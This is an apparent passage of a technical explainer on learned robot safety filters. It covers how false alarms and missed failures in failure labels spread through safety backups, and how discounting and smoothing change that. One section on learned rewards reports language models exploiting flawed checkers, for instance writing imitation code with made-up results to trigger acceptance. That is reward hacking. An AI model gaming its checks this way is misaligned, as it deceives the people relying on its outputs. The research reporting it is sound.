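If i(s) = 1, the second term is zero and b is 1 whatever happens later. If i(s) = 0, b takes the best value at the next state. A state is doomed when b(s, a) = 1 for every action, which is the every-action rule in different notation.

The right-hand side of the equation is an operator that takes one candidate for b and returns another. A *fixed point* is a candidate that the operator returns unchanged. The operator in ordinary discounted reinforcement learning is a contraction, meaning that each application brings any two candidates closer together, so it can have only one fixed point. The binary operator is not a contraction and can have many.

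A resting state's only successor is itself. If it is unflagged, the equation only requires its b to equal itself, which both 0 and 1 satisfy. The original bag example, with no tray, therefore has two fixed points. In the correct one, b is 0 at rest, and s₁ and s₂ are safe too. In the other, b is 1 at rest, and every state is marked unsafe. The tray adds a second resting state whose b can be either 0 or 1, making four fixed points. In two of them, exactly one of the resting states is wrongly marked unsafe.

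Castellano and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. One spurious fixed point marks every state as unsafe. In every other fixed point, the states marked safe form a region where the agent can stay forever without failing, and no unflagged state outside the region has an action that leads into it. No doomed state is therefore marked safe, but the region can still be too small, as when the tray is missing.

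The spurious solution looks exactly like the damage from a false alarm. In the bag example without the tray, it assigns the same values as a correct backup with the resting state flagged. So if a trained filter refuses everything, the reason may be a wrong label at a bottleneck, or the labels may be perfect and training may have settled on the wrong solution. (The tree equation has the same feature: q = 1 solves it at every error rate, because "everything is lost" is always consistent with itself.)

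A program that stores b in a table can avoid the problem by starting with every state marked safe. A neural network is harder to control, because training on some states also shifts its output at others. Castellano and colleagues therefore give the network state–action pairs known to be safe. These can come, for example, from near the system's equilibrium, where it stays put if nothing disturbs it, or from the trajectories of a controller known to be safe. The pairs keep the label 0 throughout training, so a function equal to 1 everywhere can't fit the data.

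The known-safe pairs also protect states upstream of them. If an unflagged state has an action that leads to a known-safe state, the equation makes that action safe, and the same rule then applies to the unflagged states before it. A safe region from which the agent can't reach any known-safe pair doesn't get this protection.

The training procedure alternates between acting and relabelling. The agent picks a random action from those the network currently classifies as safe and records the resulting transition. The program then uses the right-hand side of the equation to compute a label for each recorded transition, and adds transitions labelled 1/2 or more to a set of unsafe examples. It trains the network until the network classifies every safe and unsafe example correctly, then recomputes the labels, and repeats these steps until the labels match the network's classifications.

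Castellano and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, with five possible torques and a small grid of known-safe pairs near the upright position. Over five training runs, their method failed less often during training than the discounted safety backup of Fisac and colleagues. After training, it was almost perfectly safe while still choosing among a wide range of actions. The discounted backup reached full safety only with cautious thresholds that left it fewer actions. They report that the known-safe pairs helped prevent collapse into the all-unsafe solution. The test covered only one two-dimensional system, and it included no false alarms because the failure labels came directly from the pendulum's angle.

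Known-safe data would not undo a false alarm, because the equation sets b to 1 wherever i is 1, however safe the following states are. In the bag example, a false alarm on s₂ removes s₁ from the safe set even if the designer has declared the table safe. The data could help expose some errors, though. If a false alarm falls on a known-safe pair, no function can satisfy both the equation and the data, and a designer who compared the labels with the data before training would find the conflict.

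## When a missed failure leaves a hole in the failure set

The backup never undoes a false alarm on a safe state, but it can repair a failure that the classifier missed. It takes a minimum over the whole future, so a failure label on a later state can make up for the missing one.

Suppose the classifier misses a failure state m, so that ℓ̂(m) = +1 although ℓ(m) = −1. The value the backup gives m then depends only on what the robot can do next. If every action leads to a state with value −1, m also gets −1. If at least one action leads to a state with value +1, m gets +1 and is a *hole*, a failure state that the backup treats as safe.

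If there are no false alarms and the backup gives −1 to every missed failure, it returns the true safe set. Missed failures can only enlarge the safe set, so the returned set contains every truly safe state. From any state in the returned set, some sequence of actions stays among states with value +1 forever. None of those states is a labelled or missed failure, so the sequence avoids all real failures.

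### What happens after the failure

Suppose the classifier misses the first frame of a spill, when one sweet has just landed and is still a blur, but recognises every later frame. Spilled sweets stay on the table, so every action from the first frame leads to a frame labelled as a failure, and the next update gives the first frame −1. The states before it also get −1, one update later than they would have without the miss.

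A late mark by an annotator can be harmless for the same reason. At 15 frames per second, marking the spill half a second late leaves seven or eight failure frames labelled "safe", but the robot can't get from any of them to a table without sweets. The late mark does give the classifier some training examples of spilled sweets labelled "safe", but if the classifier still recognises the aftermath, the backup returns the correct safe set.

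When a missed failure is brief, the backup doesn't fill the hole. For example, an arm might brush a glass while reaching past it. The glass rocks and settles, and the arm moves on. If the classifier misses the contact, the backup gives the contact state the value of the state after it, which is +1.

A contact that lasts several frames leaves a hole in the failure set only if the classifier misses it in every frame. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models on single camera observations, counting any disturbance of a protected object, even mere contact, as a failure. The best model overall missed 43.6% of the failures. At that rate, if errors were independent from frame to frame, the model would miss a three-frame contact entirely 8% of the time and a five-frame contact 1.6% of the time. Consecutive frames look alike, though, so the real figures are probably higher.

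A contact shorter than 67 milliseconds can also fall between two frames at 15 frames per second, and then there is no failure image to label. Mootz and colleagues avoid this in simulation by recording a violation during an action in the state that the action reaches. (Marking all frames after a failure extends the same idea to the rest of the recording.)

The worst failure to miss is one in which the robot can remain. Suppose a delivery robot has driven into a glass door and the classifier doesn't label this state, m, as a failure. The robot can stay where it is, so m is one of its own successors, and V̂(m) starts at +1 and stays there through every update. The backup therefore treats the crash site as safe, just like the table on which the robot could lay the bag. In the five-state bag example, if the classifier misses s₅, the starting row contains no −1 for the updates to spread.

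This case requires the classifier to make the same error at every visit. A trained classifier gives the same output for the same image, so it repeats the mistake at every step if the scene doesn't change. If the errors were redrawn independently at each visit with a 5% miss rate, the chance of ten misses in a row would be about one in ten trillion.

Kim and colleagues set up a resting failure on hardware. Their robot's task controller held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. A filter that used both an infrared and an ordinary camera always lifted it, while one that used only the ordinary camera failed to do so 85% of the time. The infrared training labels were sound, but the ordinary camera often couldn't show the difference between hot and overheated wax.

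A resting hole explains only part of that result. In a separate prediction test, the ordinary-camera model misclassified 1.8% of samples as safe and 14.9% as failures. In one example, it predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. If lifting and waiting both seem to end in failure, the maximum over actions gives the robot little guidance to lift.

### One action is enough

A false alarm removes an unflagged state upstream only if every action from that state leads to a state with value −1. A hole spreads under a weaker condition, because the backup certifies a doomed state if its label is acceptable and at least one action leads to a state already certified. The backup then applies the same rule to the states that lead to it.

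The error does not spread beyond the doomed set, because every state outside it is safe and already has the value +1. In the bag example, missing s₅ changes the values of s₃, s₄ and s₅ but not those of s₁ and s₂. The filter still behaves differently at s₂, where it now lets the robot pull.

How far back the error spreads therefore depends on how early the failure becomes unavoidable. The car from the earlier example, driving at a wall at 10 m/s with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s², needs two seconds to stop. A crash can be unavoidable for almost 30 frames before impact, and a single hole in the failure set at the wall can cause all of those frames to be marked safe. At 30 m/s, the figure is 90 frames.

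More actions make this worse. Suppose that every route from a doomed state reaches a failure after n steps, that each failure is brief and followed by a safe state, and that the classifier misses each failure independently with probability 1%. If each state has one action, there is only one failure ahead, so the backup has a 1% chance of wrongly certifying the doomed state as safe, whatever the value of n. If each state has two actions and routes never rejoin, there are 2ⁿ failures ahead, and missing any one of them is enough to cause the error, so the chance rises to 1 − 0.99^(2ⁿ).

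| Steps before the failure | Wrongly certified, one action per state | Wrongly certified, two actions per state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 1% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 1% | 27.5% |
| 10 | 1% | 99.997% |

With false alarms, by contrast, the corridor did far worse than the tree. Having a choice of actions lets the robot go around a false alarm, but it also gives the backup more actions that could lead to a hole.

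An opponent reverses the effect again. Suppose that after each action the wind picks one of two outcomes, as in the robust backups described earlier. The backup now certifies a doomed state only if some action has two certified outcomes. If h is the chance that a successor is wrongly certified, the chance one step upstream is

1 − (1 − h²)².

A 5% miss rate falls to 0.5% one step upstream and 0.005% two steps upstream. The miss rate keeps shrinking if it starts below about 62%. So in these trees, planning for the worst wind makes the backup more sensitive to false alarms and much less sensitive to missed failures.

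### Holes in a barrier

Routes in a real state space do rejoin, so the tree overstates how many separate failures lie ahead. The relevant count is the number of distinct failure states that the robot can reach. For example, a fixed-wing drone could be flying through a canyon, too fast to turn round, with a row of cables strung across its path. Clipping a cable counts as a failure, but the drone then flies on into open air, so the failure is brief. If we divide the row into 20 positions that the drone can still reach, all 20 are failure states.

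Every state from which the drone can reach only this row is doomed. If the classifier misses each position independently with probability 5%, the chance of at least one hole is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A single hole makes the backup certify as safe every state from which the drone can steer to it. Although the classifier labels 95% of the barrier correctly on average, the barrier fails more than half the time.

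A thicker barrier helps, but how much depends on whether the drone can move sideways. With three rows, a given straight path is open only if the classifier misses all three of its positions, which has probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%. If the drone can reach any position in the next row, it needs only one hole in each row, and the chance of that is 26%. The table's second column shows the effect of a 43.6% miss rate, which comes from the test by Tabbara and colleagues. That test used household objects, so the column doesn't estimate how well the model would detect cables.

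| | 5% miss rate | 43.6% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| One row, at least one hole | 64% | over 99.9% |
| Three rows, one given straight path open | 0.0125% | 8.3% |
| Three rows, any of 20 straight paths open | 0.25% | 82% |
| Three rows, free movement between them | 26% | over 99.9% |

Several of the eleven models would do far worse because they labeled almost every image acceptable. Tabbara and colleagues call this "the wrong bias for safety filtering".

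These figures all assume independent errors. If low sun instead hides a whole row at once 5% of the time, the chance that a single row has a hole falls from 64% to 5%, although the entire row is then open. But if the sun hides all three rows together, the chance that a given straight path is open rises from 0.0125% to 5%, which is 400 times as high and removes most of the benefit of a thick barrier.

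*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own experiment, which added errors at rates of 10%, 30% and 50% to the detector that signals when a robot has completed a command. At 10%, neither false reports of success nor missed successes did any harm. At higher rates, false reports of success, which resemble missed failures, did far more harm than missed successes. But the study drew its errors independently across states, and it cautions that a real detector may repeat a mistake over many consecutive states, which could make missed successes much more harmful than they appeared.

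### Why the safety policy finds the holes

The miss rate is how often the classifier misses failures in a fixed set of images. The safety policy doesn't visit states in the same proportions as that set, because it takes the action with the highest V̂. Suppose a doomed robot has 20 actions, each leading to a different failure, and the classifier has missed one of those failures. Choosing an action at random would lead to the missed failure 5% of the time, but the safety policy always chooses the action that leads there, because it is the only one with a positive value.

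In a doomed state, that choice may make little difference, since the robot will fail whatever it does. The serious damage happens one step earlier, in states that are still safe. There, the filter lets the task controller continue towards the hole, as it did at s₂. When the filter does take over, the safety policy may also steer towards it.

With margins of exactly ±1, a real refuge and a hole have the same value, so taking the maximum doesn't favor either one. Learned margins are graded, so a hole can have a higher value than a real refuge. Suppose lowering the bag passes through a frame that is ambiguous to the classifier and gets a margin of 0.3, while the frames along the pull get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 because the spilled sweets end up hidden behind the bag. Ignoring discounting, V̂ is 0.3 after lowering and 0.8 after pulling. With a threshold of 0.4, the filter allows the pull and blocks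 the lowering. If another proposal triggers an override, the safety policy pulls.

A missed failure is therefore more dangerous when its wrong safety margin is large than when it is small, because the maximum compares that margin with the correct margins of the alternatives. A failure that the camera can't see is likely to get a large margin, since the image looks like an ordinary safe scene.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies the general problem for errors in the dynamics. It calls a learned model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another under the model but lower under the true dynamics. It proves that exploitation is unavoidable on sufficiently large sets of policies, apart from degenerate cases. It also shows that a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues about wrong reward functions follows from the same theory. These results concern discounted sums, not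 the safety backup, and they show only that some pair of policies is in the wrong order, not that the optimiser picks a bad policy.

The optimiser also has to find a hole for it to matter. A backup on a grid checks every action at every state, so it can't miss a hole. A reinforcement learner samples actions in a world model, so it may never reach a narrow hole, although a neural network can spread a wrong value from one state to others that look similar.

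### Wrongly safe states in practice

The closest documented case of a safety policy using such states comes from Seo and colleagues. In their illustration, a simulated car must avoid two regions, but the training data never shows it entering one of them. When the world model simulates the car driving into that region, the car jumps back out to a safe state. The backup can therefore treat entering the failure region as a way to reach safety.

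Seo and colleagues also tested filters on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Across 1,000 starting positions, the task controller alone failed 41% of the time. An ordinary latent safety filter reduced that to 30%, and a version that treats unfamiliar predictions as failures reduced it to 20%. They report that the ordinary filter overestimated the safety of unfamiliar actions, so its own safety policy sometimes proposed unsafe ones.

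More often, the documented harm is that the filter intervenes too late. *When World Models Lie* describes a robot arm carrying a globe past a vase. Errors in the world model misplaced the boundary of the unsafe set, so the filter took over only after the vase had tilted too far to recover.

The failure set can have a hole even when the classifier is correct. In the rice-pouring task of Kim and colleagues, the camera could detect a spill once it had happened but not whether the opaque bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that then caused one. Adding a touch sensor reduced this to one sequence.

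The share of states wrongly classified as safe may also be a poor guide to how well the policy avoids crashes. In the simulated driving task of Nakamura and colleagues, the learned value function wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe, compared with 1.1% for a version with access to the exact state. From 250 starting states where safety was possible, the policy from the learned value function crashed 10 times and the policy from the exact-state version crashed 4 times. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign that fewer wrongly safe states meant fewer crashes.

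The errors in these cases came from the world model, from what the camera could see, or from the approximation of V, so none of the cases isolates the effect of a wrong label. The cases show that safety policies act on states wrongly marked safe, and the backup would treat such a state the same way if a bad label had caused the error.

### The same asymmetry in learned rewards

Most experiments that deliberately add errors to the labels use ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent collects rewards. In that setting, a missed failure corresponds to rewarding the wrong behaviour, and a false alarm to withholding a reward for the right behaviour.

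Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, used vision-language models to reward game-playing agents for following written instructions. Across three games, these agents scored 41% to 49% lower than agents given a bonus for exploring. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the goal was to take a key and leave the room, the agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs.

Huang and colleagues compared the two errors by altering a correct reward in two ways. One version withheld a share of the rewards the agent had earned. The other kept them all and added a small one-off reward of 0.1 at the same share of locations on the map. Adding rewards lowered the final score more than withholding them. The comparison isn't fully even, because a given percentage of the map contains many more locations than there are subgoals to withhold rewards from. Their theorem shows that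 undeserved rewards raise an upper bound on the agent's shortfall and withheld ones don't, but it doesn't prove that the shortfall itself is larger with undeserved rewards. They acknowledge that their tasks, where rewards are very rare, may exaggerate the effect.

Later work on language models found that the pattern of errors matters as well as their direction. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on rewards with random errors. The peak score was 0.896 when the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers and rejected 50% of correct ones, and 0.878 when the two rates were swapped. According to the study, which used a single random seed, such differences don't establish that either kind of error is generally preferable.

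Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added random and systematic errors to a checker for decimal sums. Random errors only slowed training. Systematically rejecting correct answers in a common format also only slowed it, because the model learned to avoid that format and then improved as usual. Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted near misses, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to almost 100% by about step 50, and the model stopped improving. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "python", the model began writing imitation code with made-up results.

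*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the "python" error cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. An error triggered by the opening word "Certainly" left accuracy at 64.3%, since a model can say that and still do the sum. The review concludes that such an error is exploitable only if the policy can reach its trigger, which matches the rule for holes. Egashira and colleagues also report that the error rate at the start of training didn't predict the outcome, and that training could collapse even when the checker at first accepted very few wrong answers.

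One trigger in the review worked only half the time, and the model never learned to exploit it because the average advantage was too small. Such inconsistency offers less protection with a robot's failure classifier, which makes the same mistake whenever it sees the same image, so a missed failure keeps its full positive margin on every visit.

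## How discounting limits the reach of a label

Learned versions of the safety backup add a discount factor γ so that the equation has only one solution. The discount also limits how many steps upstream a failure label can make the value negative, whether the label is correct or a false alarm.

### Why learned backups discount

When margins lie between −1 and +1, the undiscounted backup leaves V unchanged if it is −5 at every state or −7 at every state, so the gap of 2 between these two value functions never closes. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) use such constants in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* to show that the backup is not a contraction.

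Fisac and colleagues made the backup a contraction by mixing in the current margin:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }.

If two candidate solutions differ by at most d at any state, applying the right-hand side to both leaves them differing by at most γd. The first term is the same for both, so it cancels. Neither taking the best action nor taking the minimum with the same ℓ(s) can widen the gap, and the factor γ then shrinks it. Repeated updates therefore bring all candidates together, and the equation has exactly one solution.

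Discounting removes the false solution in which the resting state of the bag example has the value −1 even though its label is correct. With γ = 0.9, a starting value of −1 becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8 after one update. It becomes positive at the seventh update and approaches +1 with further updates.

The discount factor can also be interpreted as a probability, as Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the episode continues with probability γ. If it ends instead, only the current margin counts. V is then roughly the worst margin the robot can expect to meet before the episode ends.

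The discounted backup can differ from the expected worst margin when a near miss comes before a failure. Suppose the margins are 0.1, 1 and −1, in that order, and γ is 0.5. The expected worst margin is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × (−1) = −0.175, but the discounted backup gives +0.05 because it averages over the future before it takes the minimum. The two agree if the margins never rise on the way to the failure.

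### The reach of one label

Consider a corridor in which each state leads only to the next. Every state has the margin m except the last, which is a failure with margin −c. One step before the failure, the backup gives (1 − γ)m − γc. Each further step upstream mixes in another share of m, so k steps before the failure

V = m − (m + c)γᵏ.

The probability interpretation gives the same result. The episode lasts long enough to reach the failure with probability γᵏ, and the worst margin is then −c. Otherwise, the worst margin is m.

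V is negative as long as γᵏ is greater than m/(m + c). The largest such k is the reach of the label.

| Safe margin | Failure margin | Reach at γ = 0.9 | Reach at γ = 0.99 | Reach at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 6 | 68 | 692 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 22 | 238 | 2,396 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0 | 9 | 95 |

At 15 frames per second, the reaches in the first row are 0.4, 4.5 and 46 seconds. For a given γ, the reach is a fixed number of steps, so these times halve at 30 frames per second.

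The other two rows show that the size of the classifier's scores matters with discounting. In the undiscounted backup, a failure score of −0.1 spreads as far as a score of −1. With γ = 0.99, a score of −0.1 spreads 9 steps through states with margin 1, while a score of −1 spreads 68. This gives some protection if the classifier is less confident in its false alarms than in its correct alarms. But a confident false alarm spreads 238 steps if the surrounding states have a margin of only 0.1, meaning the classifier is barely confident that they are acceptable.

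Raising a filter's threshold also extends a label's reach. With margins of ±1 and γ = 0.99, the value V at a state k steps before a failure label exceeds 0.4 only when γᵏ is below 0.3, so a filter that requires V > 0.4 rejects states up to 119 steps before the label.

In the earlier example of an endless corridor with random false alarms, any error rate above zero removed every state from the safe set when there was no discount. With a discount and margins of ±1, the nearest flagged state ahead determines the value, so the backup rejects a state only if that state or one within reach is flagged. If the reach is R steps and the false-alarm rate is p, the share of states lost is 1 − (1 − p)ᴿ⁺¹.

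| False alarm rate p | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | No discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 50% | 100% |
| 1% | 6.8% | 50% | 99.9% | 100% |

At γ = 0.9, a classifier that is wrong on 1% of states costs the corridor only 7% of its states.

### True failures lose reach too

The corridor in that calculation contained no real failures. The backup treats correct and incorrect labels the same way, so discounting also limits the reach of a real failure. Every doomed state farther upstream gets a positive value, even if all the labels are right.

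Discounting can only err by adding states to the safe set. The discounted backup averages ℓ(s) with the smaller of ℓ(s) and the best next value, so its result is never below that smaller value, which is what the undiscounted backup returns. By the order property, the discounted V is therefore at least as high as the undiscounted V at every state.

The car in the earlier example drives at a wall at 10 m/s and needs two seconds to stop. With margins of ±1 and γ = 0.9, V turns negative only about 3.6 m from the wall, where even full braking would end in a crash within 0.4 seconds. A filter with a threshold of zero takes over there, and the car hits the wall at about 8 m/s. With γ = 0.99, the reach is 4.5 seconds, which covers the two seconds the car needs. At 30 m/s, however, the car needs six seconds and 90 m to stop. The filter brakes about 85 m from the wall, and the car still hits it at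 about 7 m/s.

With discounting, whether a failure label reaches a state depends on how long the robot can delay the failure from there, because the maximum over actions is now achieved by postponing it. The undiscounted backup with margins of ±1 gives every doomed state the value −1, whether the crash is one second away or ten. The discounted backup gives a nearer crash a lower value, which is useful for a safety policy, but enough delay can then make a doomed state look safe. Suppose a drone has one minute of battery left and nowhere to land. By circling, it can delay the crash for 900 steps at 15 steps per second. That is longer than the 692-step reach of γ = 0.999, so even this discount factor gives the drone's state a positive value.

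Discounting also makes the timing of labels more important. Without a discount, marking a spill half a second late was harmless as long as the classifier recognised the later frames. With γ = 0.9, a label reaches back only six frames, but the late mark leaves seven or eight frames of real spill labelled acceptable, so no state before the spill gets a negative value. With γ = 0.99, a label reaches back 68 frames, and the same mistake takes up only seven or eight of them.

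An early label on a state that is already doomed does not change the values in the undiscounted backup, but it helps in the discounted one because the negative values extend back from the earliest labelled frame. If an annotator marks the spill half a second early and those frames are doomed, the negative values at γ = 0.9 cover 13 or 14 frames before the spill instead of six.

A discount can also err towards pessimism. Hsu and colleagues study *reach-avoid* problems, in which the robot must reach a target while avoiding failures. They prove that their discounted backup never includes a state from which the robot can't succeed, and they contrast this with the safety-only version. The two differ because an episode that ends early means that the robot avoided failure in the safety-only problem, but that it never reached the target in the reach-avoid problem.

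With scores of ±1, a state k steps from the target gets a value of −1 + 2γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, this value is negative for k > 68, so the backup marks the target as out of reach from those states. If a false alarm blocks the only route to the target, every state before it gets −1 regardless of distance, just as it would without discounting.

### Raising γ during training

The usual way to recover the distant failures is *annealing*, starting training with a low γ and raising it towards 1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) proves that the discounted solutions converge to the undiscounted safety values as γ approaches 1, even when an adversary disturbs the system. The paper assumes that its γ is close enough to 1 to ignore the difference. Rao and colleagues also define their safe set in this limit.

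How close γ must be to 1 depends on how far ahead the failures are. With margins of ±1, a failure 1,000 steps ahead makes V negative only if γ is above 0.9993. Annealing γ past that value also lets a false alarm 1,000 steps ahead make V negative, so no setting of γ can preserve the effect of a real failure at that distance and remove the effect of a false alarm.

Annealing also requires more computation. Each update is only guaranteed to shrink the gap between two candidates by the factor γ, so halving it can take 7 updates at γ = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Each of these numbers is one more than the corresponding reach in the first row of the table, because both come from comparing γᵏ with one half. *λ-Reachability* describes the same conflict in the discounted equation, where stable training requires γ below 1 but accurate values require γ near 1.

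That paper tested the discounted backup on a simulated humanoid robot, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. The robot had three tasks: keeping its balance after disturbances on flat ground, doing the same on rough ground, and avoiding balls. The aim was to predict whether a given walking policy would stay safe, not to find the safest policy. Among states from which the robot later failed, the learned value function rated 49% as safe on flat ground and about 60% in each of the other two tasks. Its warnings covered only about 22% of the time available before the failure. On the real robot, it missed 45% of the states that led to failure in the balance task and 72% in the ball task.

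*λ-Reachability* attributes these errors mainly to learning one step at a time, and its multi-step targets did much better. The discount may still be a partial cause, since the multi-step version also lets distant failures keep more of their weight. The results do show that negative values may not reach as far as the formula allows, even when γ ends at 0.99, because the formula describes the exact solution and a network may not learn a close approximation of it.

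### Discounting inside the minimum

Some methods put γ in a different place:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), γ maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }.

In the corridor, a state k steps before the failure now gets −cγᵏ, which moves toward zero as k grows but stays negative. A true failure therefore gives every doomed state a negative value, whatever γ is, and a false alarm still spreads without limit, as it did without a discount.

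When the best next value is below ℓ(s), both equations move it a fraction 1 − γ of the way towards a reference value. In Fisac and colleagues' version, the reference is the current margin, which is positive at acceptable states, so a negative value becomes positive after enough steps. In the other version, the reference is zero, so a negative value can approach zero but not cross it.

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) uses this form to monitor robot arms that have learned to grasp objects from demonstrations. Its margin combines scores for whether the camera has the object in view, whether the scene resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed. It replaces the maximum over actions with the action the robot's own policy would take, and it counts a state and action as safe if their value is at least zero. The training data come from about 500 simulated runs per task,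 about 40% of which fail.

The grasp score could introduce a false alarm into such a system because it defaults to zero when the software that outlines the object fails completely. Ahmed and Begum report that outlining errors affected less than 2% of frames. But if one of these errors pushes the combined margin below zero, the equation also makes every earlier state on that run negative, no matter how far back it is.

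El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) give this kind of discount a firmer theoretical basis in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*. They multiply the margin at each future moment by a positive weight that decays with time, then take the minimum. A positive weight doesn't change the margin's sign, so the value is negative exactly when the trajectory can enter the set. They prove that the matching backup is a contraction and that its only solution is this value function. Their proofs concern reaching a target, but they note that the avoidance problem works the same way with the best and worst controls exchanged.

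### What happens to the safe values

The weights shrink positive margins too. If a robot stays safe forever with a margin of 1, the weighted margins are 1, γ, γ², and so on, with a lower limit of zero. Every state that is safe forever therefore has the value zero, whether the robot passes an obstacle by a centimetre or a metre. Doomed states differ from safe ones in the backup only by having the value −cγᵏ instead of 0.

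With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, a doomed state 100 steps before failure has the value −0.37, and one 500 steps before failure has −0.0066. An exact calculation distinguishes −0.0066 from zero, but a neural network may not. Suppose the network's output can be wrong by 0.01 in either direction. To avoid rejecting safe states, the designer has to lower the threshold to −0.01. The filter is then certain to reject a doomed state only if its true value is below −0.02, which means failure is at most 389 steps away at γ = 0.99, or 37 steps at γ = 0.9. If the error can be 0.1, the limit at γ = 0.99 falls to 160 steps.

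Even 160 steps is more than the 68 that a label reaches under the other discounted backup with exact values. Because discounting inside the minimum lets labels reach further, it seems the better choice for real failures when margins are ±1 and the network is reasonably accurate, but it is the worse choice for false alarms.

With a usual threshold, such as the block simulation's requirement that V exceed 0.4, a filter would reject every state whose exact infinite-horizon value is zero, including the resting states. Values can be positive in tasks that end. For example, if a run lasts 100 more steps with a margin of 1 throughout, its value at γ = 0.99 is 0.37. The grasping tasks of Ahmed and Begum do end, so their values can be positive, but the size of those values depends on how much of the task remains.

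Akametalu and colleagues had seen this problem with discounting signed margins. Discounting shrinks a positive margin more the further ahead it lies, which makes it more likely to be the minimum, when a discount should make it less likely. For example, with γ = 0.99, a margin of 1 that lies 200 steps ahead counts as 0.13 and displaces a present margin of 0.2.

Their solution was to choose an upper limit L on the margin, subtract it before discounting and add it back afterwards. In discrete time, this gives

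V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), (1 − γ)L + γ maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }.

The future value now moves towards L, the largest margin allowed anywhere. Safe states keep their ordinary margins, but a failure no longer makes the value negative at every distance. V is negative only while γᵏ is greater than L/(L + c), so the reach depends on L and not on the margins near the failure. Akametalu and colleagues note that L is usually the largest distance in the region under study. If that is 10 m and the failure margin is −1 m, the reach at γ = 0.99 is 9 steps. The version of Fisac and colleagues would reach 68 steps through states with a margin of 1 m. Since L is never smaller than the local margin, the reach in a corridor is never longer than in the version of Fisac and colleagues.

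The table compares the exact solutions at γ = 0.99, with a failure margin of −1 and L = 1.

| Backup | Reference value | Reach, safe margin 1 | Reach, safe margin 0.1 | Value of a state with margin m that is safe forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | none | unlimited | unlimited | m |
| Fisac and colleagues | current margin | 68 | 238 | m |
| Akametalu and colleagues | L | 68 | 68 | m |
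| Discount inside the minimum | 0 | unlimited | unlimited | 0 |

How the labels are coded can move a method from one row to another. Ganai and colleagues point out that if failures cost 1 and everything else costs 0, the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues coincides with the one that discounts inside the minimum. In terms of margins, acceptable states then have ℓ = 0 instead of +1. If a designer makes this change without changing γ, each failure label, including each false alarm, reaches all upstream states instead of only those within 68 steps.

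*Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) uses the same zero reference in a sum. The running cost is zero outside the set to be reached or avoided and negative inside it. The discounted sum of these costs is therefore zero if the trajectory never enters the set and negative if it does, and ordinary reinforcement learning can estimate it. The sign is reliable only if the cost is exactly zero at every state outside the set. If a classifier gave some of those states a slightly negative score, the total would be negative for any trajectory that passes through them, however many steps it takes to get there.

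*Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also discounts inside the minimum, for reach-avoid problems. For any γ between 0 and 1, a state has a positive value exactly when the robot can reach the target safely from it, so the method doesn't need annealing. Li, Lee and colleagues estimate that their method takes, in theory, 1/N of the time of annealing, which they describe as solving N equations one after another. A false alarm on the only route to the target still makes the target seem impossible to reach safely from every state before it.

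Here the successful states are the ones whose values crowd towards zero, because the score for reaching the target after k steps is multiplied by γᵏ. This is hard to avoid under Li and colleagues' guarantee of smooth values, which requires γ to be below 1/K, where K bounds how much one step of the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states. In their one-dimensional example K is 1.01, so the guarantee holds only for γ below about 0.9901. At that limit, a target 500 steps away adds less than 0.007 times its margin to the value, so a small error in the network could hide a safe route.

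## Softened minima, smoother margins and averaged targets

Discounting weakens every label with distance, whether the label is right or wrong. Smoothing can be more selective, but only when applied to the margin function, where it can remove an isolated wrong label while keeping larger groups of correct ones. Designers also smooth the minimum in the backup and the targets from which a network learns V, but smoothing either one can make false alarms worse.

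### Softened minima

An ordinary minimum has a kink wherever two of its inputs are equal, which is awkward for methods that follow gradients. The usual replacement is the log-sum-exp soft minimum,

softmin(z₁, …, z_N) = −(1/κ) log(e^(−κz₁) + … + e^(−κz_N)),

where κ sets the sharpness. Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Soft-Minimum Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control Subject to Actuation Constraints*, predict where a fixed backup controller would take the robot, and they use this formula to merge the margins at many moments along that path into one number. The result always lies below the true minimum, by at most (log N)/κ. With a small κ the filter becomes overcautious, and with a large κ its gradient can be very steep where the smallest margin changes from one moment to another. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) describes the same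 trade-off.

The soft minimum never exceeds the true minimum, so one negative margin is enough to make it negative. Correct margins can't average out a false alarm, however many there are.

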